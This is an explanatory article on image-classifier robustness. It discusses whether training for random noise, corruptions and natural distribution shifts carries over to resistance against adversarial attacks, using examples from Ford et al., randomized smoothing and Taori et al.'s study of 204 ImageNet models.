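# Does robustness to naturally rare inputs carry over to robustness against adversarial search?

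## Two ways to meet a failure: by chance and by search

In machine learning, a system learns a task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. A photo classifier, for instance, is a formula with millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them gradually until the formula correctly labels most of a large set of labelled photographs. Such systems can be very accurate and still fail on some inputs, which people find either by chance or by search. A naturally rare input, such as a stop sign half hidden by snow, comes up now and then in ordinary use, and nobody chose it to cause a failure. Adversarial search means choosing inputs by optimization, by hand or by machine, to make a particular system err. An adversarial example is an input found by such a search on which the system does err.

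Researchers use the word robustness for resistance to both chance failures and failures found by search, though they have mostly studied the two separately. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, describe one research community that studies small worst-case changes to images and another that studies shifts in the kind of images a model receives. Whether training against one kind of failure also protects against the other matters to anyone deciding if a system is safe enough to release. For example, a carmaker that can collect more pictures of snowy signs would like to know whether doing so also protects against a vandal with stickers. In the other direction, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that if a powerful adversary tries and fails to make a system misbehave, this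 is strong evidence that unforeseen randomness will not make it misbehave either. The stakes are highest for AI systems where a single failure could be a catastrophe, because a low average failure rate may not be good enough.

### The error set

A system's error set, E, is the set of every possible input on which it gives a wrong or unacceptable output. A photo classifier's error set contains every picture it would mislabel, and a chat model's contains every conversation that would end in an unacceptable reply. Retraining a system changes its error set.

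The failure rate is the probability that an input from a stated distribution D falls in E:

$$p = \Pr_{x \sim D}[x \in E]$$

A failure rate means little without D, the mix of inputs that a particular kind of use produces. A driving system's failure rate in Arizona is a poor guide to its failure rate in a Norwegian winter. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) estimated accident probabilities for self-driving software, and they stress that such a probability is only meaningful if one can estimate the base distribution of normal traffic. They still settled for a probability because they consider it unreasonable to demand safety in every scenario, since other drivers can cause a crash whatever the car does.

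Worst-case robustness is the absence of failures anywhere in a stated set of allowed inputs, however improbable each of them is. Probability drops out, and in its place one needs a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do, which security researchers call a threat model. The usual threat model for images hands the attacker an ordinary photograph x and lets them add a small change δ. The perturbation budget ε caps the size of δ, and a norm is the ruler that measures that size:

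$$\|\delta\|_q = \Big(\sum_k |\delta_k|^q\Big)^{1/q}$$

When q = 2, the norm is ordinary straight-line distance. As q goes to infinity, only the largest single change counts, and the norm is called ℓ∞. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers. If each runs from 0 to 1, an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 can change every one of them by about 3 per cent of its range, which a person would hardly notice. The same change can measure as much as 1.74 in straight-line distance, so a budget is usable only if its norm is also given.

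A classifier is robust at x if no permitted perturbation δ takes x + δ into the error set E. Ford and colleagues score robustness as the share of ordinary images for which this holds, $\Pr_{x \sim D}[d(x, E) > \epsilon]$, where d(x, E) is the distance from x to the nearest error. This score still averages over ordinary images, but a single error within ε of an image is enough for that image to count against the classifier.

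Real attackers rarely keep to such budgets. The writer of a malicious program can change anything about it as long as it still does its damage. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) distinguishes attackers by whether they choose the starting input or receive a random one, and by whether they must keep the change imperceptible or only preserve the content. Carlini and colleagues concede that small-norm budgets match real threats badly, but argue that a system that fails within such a tight budget will almost certainly fail against less restricted attackers, and that the budget at least gives everyone the same well-defined problem.

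### Tiny in probability, close to everything

A system could be right on nearly every input and still have an error very close to nearly every input. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), an early paper on adversarial examples, suggests that these errors may have extremely low probability and yet be dense, "much like the rational numbers". *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) develops this comparison with a classifier that sorts numbers into positive and negative and is right on every number except fractions, which it always gets wrong. A real number picked at random has zero probability of being a fraction, so the classifier passes any random test. But it is wrong on 3.14, 3.1416 and the fractions even closer to π.

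The same paper notes a weakness in the comparison, which is that nothing explains why training would produce so strange a rule. Geometry supplies a less contrived example. On an ordinary globe, a polar cap with 1 per cent of the surface reaches less than 12 degrees from the pole, and most of the globe is far from it. In many dimensions, nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to the equator, so a cap with 1 per cent of the surface has to stretch almost to the equator. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) uses this to prove a limit for any classifier of points on a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions. If the classifier gets a share μ of the points wrong, the average distance from a point to the nearest error is at most about $\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)/\sqrt{n}$, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For μ = 1 per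 cent and n = 500, that is 0.10. The limit holds for any arrangement of the errors because a cap puts them as far as possible, on average, from the other points.

They also trained a network to distinguish points on two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, in 500 dimensions. After training on 50 million points, it made no mistakes on 20 million new random ones. A search that followed the network's gradients while staying on the sphere still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from a random starting point on the inner sphere. On average, these errors were much closer to the starting points than random points are to each other, since the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

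It is less clear how far this carries over to photographs because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, real images do not spread evenly over a sphere and human perception does not follow a norm. The closeness is also not inevitable. When Gilmer and colleagues gave unlimited data to a simpler network that was well suited to the task, it reached a perfect solution with no errors. Ordinary image classifiers do show the gap, though. In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested networks on two-class tasks from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. In the median task, search found an adversarial example for about 90 per cent of the test images. Of those vulnerable images, only 0.17 per cent were misclassified after any of 2,000 random changes up to twice as large.

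### The arithmetic of chance

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each use, independently of the other uses. The chance that N uses all go well is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one failure is

$$1 - (1-p)^N$$

If p is one in a million, the chance of at least one failure is 0.1 per cent in a thousand uses and 63 per cent in a million, and a failure is almost certain in ten million. A fault can therefore go unnoticed throughout a developer's testing and appear within days of release to a large public. Carlini and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which a system fails once in a billion trials and a million random trials have just under a 0.1 per cent chance of exposing the failure.

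A run of trials without failure puts an upper limit on the failure rate. If n trials produce no failure, the largest failure rate p that remains plausible at 95 per cent confidence solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which for small p gives roughly p = 3/n. Drug safety specialists call this the rule of three, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how they use it to bound the risk of a side effect that never appeared in a trial. If none of 3,000 patients has the side effect, they can rule out a risk above one in a thousand at that confidence. The 20 million points in the sphere experiment produced no errors, so the rule puts the failure rate below about 1.5 in ten million. That bound was valid, even though the search found errors next to ordinary points.

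Measuring a small rate takes far more trials than bounding it. The number of failures in N trials is about Np, with a random scatter of about √(Np), so the relative error is about 1/√(Np). To get it down to a fraction r one needs

$$N \approx \frac{1}{p\,r^2}$$

trials, a standard result that O'Kelly and colleagues use to argue against plain random testing. For p = 10⁻⁶ and r = 10 per cent, N is 10⁸: a hundred million trials, in order to see about a hundred failures. Even that makes 10 per cent only the typical error; a 95 per cent guarantee of the same precision takes nearly four times as many.

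Search can find rare failures in far fewer attempts than chance. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) tested a simulated humanoid that had to stay on its feet and, in the median case, fell about once in 110,000 attempts. They trained a second network to predict falls, using records from earlier, clumsier versions of the same agent. Then they drew many starting poses, ran only the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the humanoid fell. The median search took 33 attempts, and across the agents, search typically reduced the number of attempts about 3,100-fold. The method depends on the earlier versions failing in ways related to the final version's failures, which was the case here but may not be elsewhere.

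The search did not make the humanoid more likely to fall in ordinary use. Uesato and colleagues treat finding a failure and estimating how often failures happen as separate tasks. To estimate the failure rate from deliberately hard trials, they give each failure less weight the more the search procedure favoured its starting pose over chance. All their poses came from the natural distribution, so random sampling would eventually have found the same falls. An attacker who can build inputs that ordinary use never produces can reach parts of the error set that add nothing to p. An attacker can also reuse an input that works, and then the independence assumed by the formulas no longer holds.

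### Training for the average and for the worst case

Ordinary training picks the parameters θ that make the average loss small, where the loss L is a number that grows as the output gets further from the right answer y:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[L(\theta, x, y)]$$

A developer who worries about rare inputs can collect or simulate more of them. If R is the distribution of those extra examples and λ the weight they get, the problem becomes

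$$\min_\theta \; (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[L(\theta, x, y)] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim R}\,[L(\theta, x, y)]$$

This is still an average, over a different mix. Adversarial training puts a maximum inside the average. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, it reads

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

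The attacker's inner problem is to find the change within the budget that raises the loss most, and the developer's outer problem is to adjust θ so that the loss stays low even with that change. In practice, the inner search starts at a random point within the budget and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss fastest, moving the result back inside the budget whenever a step leaves it. The training step then updates θ using the altered picture in place of the original. Because θ has changed, the next round needs a new search.

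Solving the inner problem exactly would give a guarantee, because if the maximum loss within the budget is small, the loss is small everywhere within it. Exact solutions are usually infeasible, so in practice training gives resistance to the searches that people have tried. The best network from Mądry and colleagues kept 46 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the strongest attacks they tested. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proposes a compromise between the average and the maximum, in which a network is trained to be robust to most changes within the budget instead of all of them. This loses less accuracy and takes less computing.

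Training can lower a network's average loss while raising its worst-case loss. Gilmer and colleagues started their simpler network from parameters that made no errors and continued ordinary training. The average loss kept falling while the worst-case loss rose, and after 1,000 steps the network had adversarial examples again.

### A word with several meanings

"Adversarial" does not always refer to a search against the system under test. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, use the term for unmodified photographs that one fixed classifier got wrong, and makers of language benchmarks likewise call a dataset adversarial after filtering out the easy questions. Others apply the word to fixed alterations, such as a standard list of misspellings or a batch of attack images prepared against an older model. These inputs can be very hard, but they stay the same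 whichever model is tested. A score on them is therefore a failure rate under an unusual distribution, and a model can improve its score even if a new search against that model still finds failures every time.

Carlini and colleagues consider tests to be of very limited use when the attacks have not been adapted to the defence. *Auto-ART* (2026), a synthesis of the robustness literature, ranks the belief that a fixed suite of attacks represents safety among the field's most consequential untested assumptions, because new attacks routinely get past suites that once seemed sufficient.

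### Three claims about transfer

Transfer is an improvement in one kind of robustness that comes from training for the other. People who say that robustness carries over may have any of these claims in mind:

- Training on naturally rare inputs makes a system harder to beat by adversarial search.
- Adversarial training makes a system better on naturally rare inputs.
- A common cause, such as a larger model or more data, improves both, and neither kind of training need do anything for the other.

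Training a model on random changes to its inputs can leave it with almost no protection against adversarial search, while adversarial training can protect it against both. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 229 models on random and worst-case changes to images. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with random noise kept its correct answers under 99.12 per cent of random changes within a small budget, but its accuracy stayed below 0.3 per cent under each of four attacks. An adversarially trained network of the same design kept its correct answers under 99.63 per cent of the random changes and was still right on 46 per cent of images under the strongest attack. The trade-off was lower accuracy on unaltered images, at 84 per cent compared with 94 per cent for the noise-trained network. However, random pixel noise is a convenient but poor substitute for naturally rare inputs such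 as a sign with snow on it.

A shared cause can easily look like transfer. If the released models that cope best with odd photographs also hold up best under attack, the reason may be that they are bigger. Mądry and colleagues found that a network needs considerably more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify ordinary images, so size could well help with both. Separating the explanations requires holding the architecture and data fixed and changing only the training. When Hendrycks and colleagues varied these factors separately and tested the models on their hard photographs, better architectures raised accuracy and adversarial training lowered it.

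## Random noise and crafted perturbations of images

Gaussian noise is an easy way to test an image classifier because it needs neither an attacker nor new photographs. A tester adds an independent random amount, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, to every number in an image. Most networks tolerate a good deal of this noise. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) describes how the boundary between a network's labels lies far from a typical image in most random directions and very close to it in a few. Despite this difference, a classifier's error rate in Gaussian noise is often a good guide to the distance from an image to the nearest error, and for the simplest classifiers it determines that distance exactly.

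### A classifier with a flat boundary

A linear classifier multiplies each number in the image by a fixed weight, adds up the results and chooses between two labels according to whether the total exceeds a threshold. Its boundary is flat, and if noise never changes the right answer, the error set for a clean image x₀ is everything on the far side. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the image across. For Gaussian noise, that part is itself a draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, whatever the direction and however many pixels there are. If the boundary is at distance d, the error rate is therefore μ = Φ(−d/σ), with Φ again the cumulative normal distribution. Solving for the distance gives

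$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

Ford and colleagues work through a case with an error rate of 1 per cent in noise of scale σ = 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, the nearest error is 2.33σ, or 0.23, away. The noise is much longer because every number in the image adds to its length. Its typical length is σ√n, or 5.54 for the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 picture. Random changes of that length cause an error one time in a hundred, while a crafted change one twenty-fourth as long is enough to cause one. In three dimensions, the same noise would typically be only about 0.17 long, less than the distance to the error.

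The formula also gives the error rate needed to keep errors a chosen distance away. For there to be no error within 0.5 of the image, which is 5σ, the error rate in noise has to fall to Φ(−5), or about 3 in 10 million. By the rule of three, confirming that rate takes about 10 million noisy copies of that one image, all classified correctly. Roughly doubling the distance, from 0.23 to 0.5, requires dividing the error rate by about 35,000. A more ordinary improvement in the error rate, from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, moves the nearest error only from 0.23 to 0.31.

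This helps explain why the noise-trained network in PRBench withstood nearly all random changes but almost no attacks. A linear classifier would need an error rate below 10⁻⁶⁷ in noise of scale 0.1 to keep its boundary 1.74 away from an image, out of reach of attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

### Curved boundaries

Neural networks do not have flat boundaries, but one theorem holds for error sets of any shape. Take the noisy versions of an image x₀ and let μ, the share of them that fall in the error set, be less than half. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which dates from 1975, limits the median distance ε* from a noisy image to the nearest error:

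$$\epsilon^* \le -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

The two sides are equal when the boundary is flat. Therefore, among all classifiers with the same error rate in noise, the errors of a linear one are as far as possible from the typical noisy image. For any classifier with an error rate of 1 per cent at σ = 0.1, at least half of the noisy images lie within 0.23 of an error.

The inequality does not limit the distance from the clean image to the nearest error. A classifier could be right on every picture within 5.71 of x₀ and wrong on every picture farther away. The length of the noise is usually close to 5.54, so about 1 per cent of noisy images would be misclassified and half of all noisy images would lie within about 0.17 of the error set. The clean image would still be 5.71 away from the nearest error. Only experiments can show whether real networks resemble this classifier or the linear one.

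Ford and colleagues examined five networks. Three classified CIFAR-10 pictures: one had ordinary training, one was trained with Gaussian noise, and one had adversarial training. The other two, one ordinary and one noise-trained, classified ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. For each test image, the researchers found the noise scale at which the network misclassified 1 per cent of noisy copies, then searched for the error nearest to the clean image. Most images lay close to the linear prediction. The adversarially trained network departed from it most, and its errors were further away than predicted. Noise training and adversarial training each improved both measurements, but noise training mostly raised the amount of noise a network could tolerate, while adversarial training mostly raised the distance to the nearest error. These distances are upper estimates,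 since a search can miss the closest error.

When they repeated the search from noisy images, the distances came close to the theoretical maximum for all five networks. Adversarial training had moved errors farther from noisy CIFAR-10 images mainly by making errors in noise rarer. Here, robustness from adversarial training mathematically has to carry over to random noise, because a classifier that often misclassifies noisy images must have errors close to typical noisy images.

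The linear formula is less accurate for individual images. One ImageNet network labelled a panda image with added noise "miniature poodle" once in a thousand trials at σ = 0.08, which suggests a "miniature poodle" error at a distance of about 0.25. A search for that label found one at 0.19, but a search that accepted any wrong label found an error at 0.024. The rate of one particular error under noise can therefore be a poor guide to the distance of the nearest error of any kind.

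A network can also resist crafted perturbations but handle random noise worse than an ordinary network. In MNIST's images of handwritten digits, nearly every pixel is either black or white, so a network can cancel small changes by comparing each pixel with a threshold. The MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained adversarially seems to do this. It resists small changes to every pixel, but its accuracy in Gaussian noise of scale 0.3 was 78 per cent, compared with 97 per cent for an ordinary network.

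Ford and colleagues nevertheless recommend noise as a check on proposed defences. They tested several that had seemed to stop attacks, such as compressing or randomly resizing an image before classifying it. Other researchers had already shown that these defences only disrupted the gradients that attackers follow. None of them improved accuracy on noisy images, so a noise test would have raised suspicion early. The MNIST network would have failed the same test despite its real resistance to small changes, so failing suggests that a defence is weak but doesn't prove it.

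### From accuracy in noise to a guarantee

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, turned accuracy in noise into a defence. Randomized smoothing starts with any classifier f and builds a second classifier, g, that decides by vote. It makes many copies of the image, adds fresh Gaussian noise to each, runs f on all of them and returns the most common label. If f gives the most common label with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B, then no change shorter than

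$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

can alter the answer of g. In practice, Cohen and colleagues set p_B to 1 − p_A, the largest value it could have, and the formula shrinks to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Suppose that σ is 0.25 and f answers "panda" for 97.7 per cent of the noisy copies. Then Φ⁻¹(p_A) is 2 and R is 0.5, so g also answers "panda" for every image within 0.5 of this one, however thorough the attacker's search.

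The proof looks for the classifier that would make the vote change fastest. Moving the image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ, and the old and new clouds overlap. Among all classifiers that give the winning label a share p_A of the old cloud, the one that gives it the smallest share of the new cloud is linear, with its boundary at right angles to δ. Its share is

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \|\delta\|_2/\sigma\big)$$

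which stays above one half as long as δ is shorter than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Nothing in this argument depends on how f works. The original classifier may have an error right next to the image, but the other noisy copies outvote it. The guarantee therefore covers g alone, and a developer who trains on noise and then releases f without the voting step does not get it.

Smoothing takes a lot of computation and lowers accuracy. Larger noise makes a given radius easier to certify but obscures more of the image. At σ = 0.1, certifying a radius of 0.5 with 99.9 per cent confidence would require the classifier to label more than 20 million noisy copies of each image, all correctly. At σ = 0.25, it requires only that 97.7 per cent of copies get the same label. With that noise, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers within 0.5 for 49 per cent of ImageNet test images, and accuracy on unaltered images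 was 67 per cent. For a radius of 3.0 they used σ = 1, and certified accuracy was 12 per cent and accuracy on unaltered images 44 per cent.

Certifying one ImageNet picture took 100,000 noisy copies and 110 seconds, while classifying it without a certificate took 100 copies and 0.15 seconds. With so few copies, the classifier abstained on 12 per cent of images because the vote was too close. An attacker can make it abstain by pushing the vote towards a tie.

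Certified accuracy has risen considerably since then. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) first clean each noisy copy with a diffusion model, a kind of image generator that learns by removing noise. They report certified accuracy on ImageNet of 74 per cent at radius 0.5, 64 per cent at 1.0 and 29 per cent at 3.0, compared with 68, 59 and 22 per cent for an earlier version of the approach. They trained the classifier on noise chosen by search to mislead it after cleaning, so a search during training improved the result of a vote over random noise. They certified only 100 ImageNet images, too few to be sure of a difference of six points, but certified accuracy also rose on 500 CIFAR-10 images, from 42.8 to 46.6 per cent at radius 1.0.

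In *Beyond Classification* (2025), adding strong noise to unattacked images and then removing it lowered a classification score from 94.9 to 80.6 and a score for outlining objects from 79.3 to 61.3. Weak noise left both scores almost unchanged.

Other recent work makes certification more efficient. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) gets larger certified radii from the same noisy copies by using tighter statistics. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certification nearly ten times faster, but it calculates the effect of noise with a local linear approximation of the network, which the original proof does not require.

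In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) certify robustness without noise by building a network whose output can never change faster than its input. The winning label's lead therefore directly gives a radius within which the label is guaranteed not to change. Their largest model, with two billion parameters, reached 22.4 per cent certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 1. That is well below the best smoothing results, but the certificates need no sampling and carry no statistical uncertainty.

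Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, warn that people may read too much into any of these certificates. A certificate guarantees that the answer stays the same within the radius, but that answer may be wrong, and the image may already have been attacked. A classifier that gave every picture the same label would get certificates for all of them. The radius also depends heavily on the norm. For a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a radius of 3.0 in straight-line distance guarantees protection against a change of only about 2/255 in every colour value at once. Rotating or shifting the picture slightly usually falls outside the guarantee.

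### Fog, blur and low contrast

Weather and camera faults also change pictures in ways that Gaussian noise does not imitate. In 2018, Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published a benchmark of 15 common corruptions, each at five levels of severity, including snow, fog, reduced contrast and several kinds of noise and blur. The ImageNet and CIFAR-10 versions are called ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C. All the corruptions are synthetic changes to existing pictures, unlike the naturally shifted photographs on which researchers have compared 204 image classifiers.

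Ford and colleagues ran their networks on both versions. On CIFAR-10-C, they averaged accuracy over the five severities. Shot noise imitates the graininess of pictures taken in poor light.

| Training | Shot noise | Glass blur | Motion blur | Fog | Contrast | All corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.3 | 51.1 | 81.2 | 90.4 | 92.2 | 76.3 |
| Gaussian noise (σ = 0.1) | 91.8 | 79.6 | 71.6 | 71.5 | 58.9 | 81.2 |
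| Adversarial | 82.8 | 80.2 | 80.5 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 80.9 |

Adversarial training and noise training each raised average accuracy by nearly five points, mostly through large gains on noise and some kinds of blur. Both also made the networks much less accurate on images with fog or low contrast, which the average alone does not show. At the most severe loss of contrast, the ordinary network was right on 86 per cent of pictures, the adversarially trained one on 55 per cent and the noise-trained one on 19 per cent.

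Even the gain on noise could be fragile. An ImageNet network trained with Gaussian noise correctly classified 57 per cent of pictures with the heaviest noise, but only 10 per cent of the same noisy pictures after JPEG compression, a change that people find hard to spot.

The distance formula works because Gaussian noise spreads equally in every direction. Some of the noise points towards the nearest error wherever it lies, so the error rate helps estimate how far away that error is. Fog does not spread this way. If fog adds 0.2 to each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture, it moves the picture by 0.2 × √3,072, or about 11, in a single direction. Gaussian noise of scale 0.1 has a total length of 5.54, but it typically moves the picture by only about 0.1 in that direction. High accuracy in noise therefore does not establish how a network will perform in fog.

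Accuracy in fog is just as uninformative about robustness to attacks. If fog moves images parallel to a linear classifier's boundary, fog of any thickness leaves the classifier's answers unchanged, but there can still be an error at a distance of 0.23 in another direction. Blur also changes an image in a structured way, removing fine detail and leaving broad shapes. Unusual objects fit the formula's assumptions even less well. A photograph of an overturned lorry is not a photograph of an upright lorry with noise added, so there is no clean image to measure from and no σ to put into the equation.

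None of this explains why noise training made networks less accurate on images with fog or low contrast. One plausible reason is that noise hides fine detail, so a network trained on it relies more on broad differences in brightness, which fog and low contrast reduce. Ford and colleagues leave the question open.

### Nearly unlimited natural data

Real photographs are poorly suited to studying the effect of more natural data, because they are limited in number and their labels are sometimes debatable. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, avoided both problems by generating 60-by-60-pixel drawings of curved lines and training a network to tell whether a line crosses itself. A program computed the right answer for each drawing. They could also estimate a drawing's difficulty by searching for the smallest change to the curve's parameters that would change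 the right answer. A line that only just crosses itself is close to the true boundary between the two answers.

After training on 66 million drawings, the network classified 98.75 per cent of new ones correctly. It did almost as well on curves from a different formula, at 98.72 per cent. Its mistakes were mostly on hard cases, with 53 per cent of misclassified drawings lying within the smallest measured distance of the true boundary, compared with 6 per cent of all drawings. But when a search could alter the pixels by a total length of 0.15, a change that is very hard to see, accuracy fell to 12.86 per cent. These adversarial errors occurred almost everywhere, including on lines with large and obvious crossings.

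More natural data had therefore made chance failures rare and confined many of them to borderline cases, but it had not removed the adversarial errors around easy ones. Those errors seem to have remained because the attacks produced pictures that the drawing program would never make. When Kindermans and Staats let the search alter only the curve itself, so that the program could have drawn every result, and recomputed the right answer each time, accuracy fell no lower than 94.8 per cent.

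They then trained a network on drawings with Gaussian noise of scale 0.08. Its accuracy under the same pixel attack was 92.84 per cent, and most of the remaining errors were close to the true boundary. The distance formula may explain why noise helped so much here. An attack of length 0.15 is shorter than 2σ, so a linear classifier would withstand it on any drawing where its error rate in noise was below 3 per cent. Withstanding a longer attack would require a far lower error rate.

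Noise training gave much weaker protection on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Kindermans and Staats had about 55 times as many training images as ImageNet has, all reliably labelled, but they expect a larger and cleaner ImageNet to have adversarial examples too. Higher resolution made their own task harder to defend. On drawings of 120 by 120 pixels, with each pixel changed by as much as before, a noise-trained network's accuracy under attack fell to 88.52 per cent, even though its accuracy without an attack was higher than on the small drawings.

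## 204 image classifiers on naturally shifted photographs

Photographs can differ from a network's training data without anyone altering them, for example when the photographer uses a different camera, stands at an odd angle or finds the object in an unlikely place. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, ran 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 test conditions, about a billion predictions in all. The conditions included both natural shifts like these and optimized attacks, so the results bear on transfer in both directions. The classifiers included 78 with ordinary training, 86 with some measure meant to make them robust, and 30 trained on far more data than the standard ImageNet training set.

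### Separating robustness from accuracy

Networks that do better on ordinary test photographs usually do better on shifted ones too. A high score on a shifted test may therefore only mean that the network is good in general. In an example from Taori and colleagues, one network is right on 80 per cent of ordinary photographs and 75 per cent of shifted ones, and another is right on 90 per cent and 76 per cent. The second scores higher on the shifted photographs, but its accuracy fell 14 points with the shift, compared with 5 for the first.

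To correct for this, they used the 78 ordinary networks to fit a curve β that predicts accuracy on shifted photographs from accuracy on ordinary ones. The effective robustness of a network f is its distance above or below that curve:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

Here acc₁ is accuracy on the ordinary test and acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted one. Suppose ordinary networks with 80 per cent accuracy usually fall to 68 on the shifted test, and those with 90 per cent usually fall to 80. The first network in the example would then have a ρ of 7 points and the second a ρ of −4.

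A robustness measure can raise ρ and still be useless, because it may make the network worse on both tests. Taori and colleagues therefore also compute relative robustness, which compares the altered network f′ with the network f that it came from:

$$\tau(f') = \mathrm{acc}_2(f') - \mathrm{acc}_2(f)$$

A measure is worth having only if both ρ and τ are positive.

### Re-collected photographs

ImageNetV2 is a second test set for ImageNet, built by following the original collection procedure as closely as possible. ObjectNet has 50,000 photographs of objects in unusual poses, from unusual angles and against varied backgrounds, and shares 113 classes with ImageNet. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) still uses it as a test. A network's accuracy on the original ImageNet test set predicted its accuracy on both of these sets almost perfectly, and neither adversarial training nor the other robustness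 methods raised accuracy much above that prediction.

Training on extra data worked slightly better. On ImageNetV2, ρ was 2.1 points for a network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes instead of the usual 1,000, and about 1.5 for several networks trained on a billion Instagram images. It was 1.1 for the most accurate network, which was trained on 300 million images collected by Google. The curve predicted that this network would lose 8.6 points, and it lost 7.5. Another network trained on the same 300 million images had a ρ of −0.23, so dataset size alone does not explain the gains.

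Taori and colleagues also trained networks on random fractions of ImageNet, from a half down to a thirty-second. Accuracy fell as the data shrank, but effective robustness did not change. More photographs of the same kind seem to move a network along the curve but not above it. The researchers suggest that the variety or quality of the labels may matter, though they did not run this controlled test on datasets larger than ImageNet.

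ImageNetV2 may be an easier test than it first seemed. Networks lose 11 to 14 points on it, but *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020) cites a later analysis that attributes most of the loss to biases in how the dataset's makers selected photographs. That analysis puts the corrected drop at 3.6 points. ObjectNet has had problems with its labels, but a substantial drop remained after another researcher accounted for them.

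### Neighbouring video frames

Two of the tests, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust, use short runs of video, each with a central frame and up to 20 neighbours that look nearly the same to a person. A network's acc₁ is its accuracy on the central frame alone. Its acc₂ is its accuracy on the worst frame, so a run counts as correct only if the network labels every frame correctly. This is a small worst-case test, using a handful of natural images instead of the vast number of changes an attacker could make.

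Adversarially trained networks did unusually well for their accuracy, with an average ρ of 6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9 on YTBB-Robust. This suggests that resistance to small crafted changes carries over to small natural ones. But for the networks that Taori and colleagues could compare directly with an ordinary ResNet-50, the average τ was negative, at −8.5 and −0.7 points respectively.

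Both results hold because adversarial training makes networks less accurate on the central frame, and the curve predicts a lower worst-frame score for a less accurate network. If the original network f lies on the curve, then

$$\tau(f') = \rho(f') - \big[\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f'))\big]$$

For the ResNet-50 versions alone, the average ρ on ImageNet-Vid-Robust was 4.3. A τ of −8.5 therefore means that the loss of ordinary accuracy lowered the score by about 13 points and the added robustness raised it by about 4. On YTBB-Robust, the loss of ordinary accuracy lowered the score by about 4.6 points and the added robustness raised it by 3.9. On average, the ordinary ResNet-50 would still have been the better choice for video.

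Neighbouring frames were also the only natural shift for which resistance to attacks predicted robustness well. Taori and colleagues left out the ordinary networks and correlated effective robustness to attacks with effective robustness to each natural shift. The correlations were 0.84 and 0.70 for the two sets of neighbouring frames, but −0.04 for ImageNetV2 and −0.19 for ObjectNet.

The video tests also provide an example of correlation without transfer. Earlier researchers had found that networks' accuracy on video correlated closely with their accuracy on pictures with altered colours. Taori and colleagues tested a network trained on pictures with altered saturation. Its accuracy fell by only 1 point when they changed the saturation, compared with 12 for an ordinary network, but it fell by 18 points on neighbouring video frames, compared with 19 for the ordinary network. Part of the earlier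 correlation probably arose because more accurate networks do better on both tests.

### The same networks under attack

Taori and colleagues ran four attacks on most of the networks, each a 100-step search. Two attacks had ℓ∞ budgets of 0.5/255 and 2/255, and two had ℓ2 budgets of 0.1 and 0.5. The table below lists ordinary accuracy, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 and, in the last column, average accuracy over the four attacks.

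| Network | Training | Ordinary accuracy (%) | ρ on ImageNetV2 (points) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 76.1 | −0.8 | 21 |
| ResNet-50 | Gaussian noise | 73.0 | 0.2 | 44 |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial | 60.5 | 0.0 | 57 |
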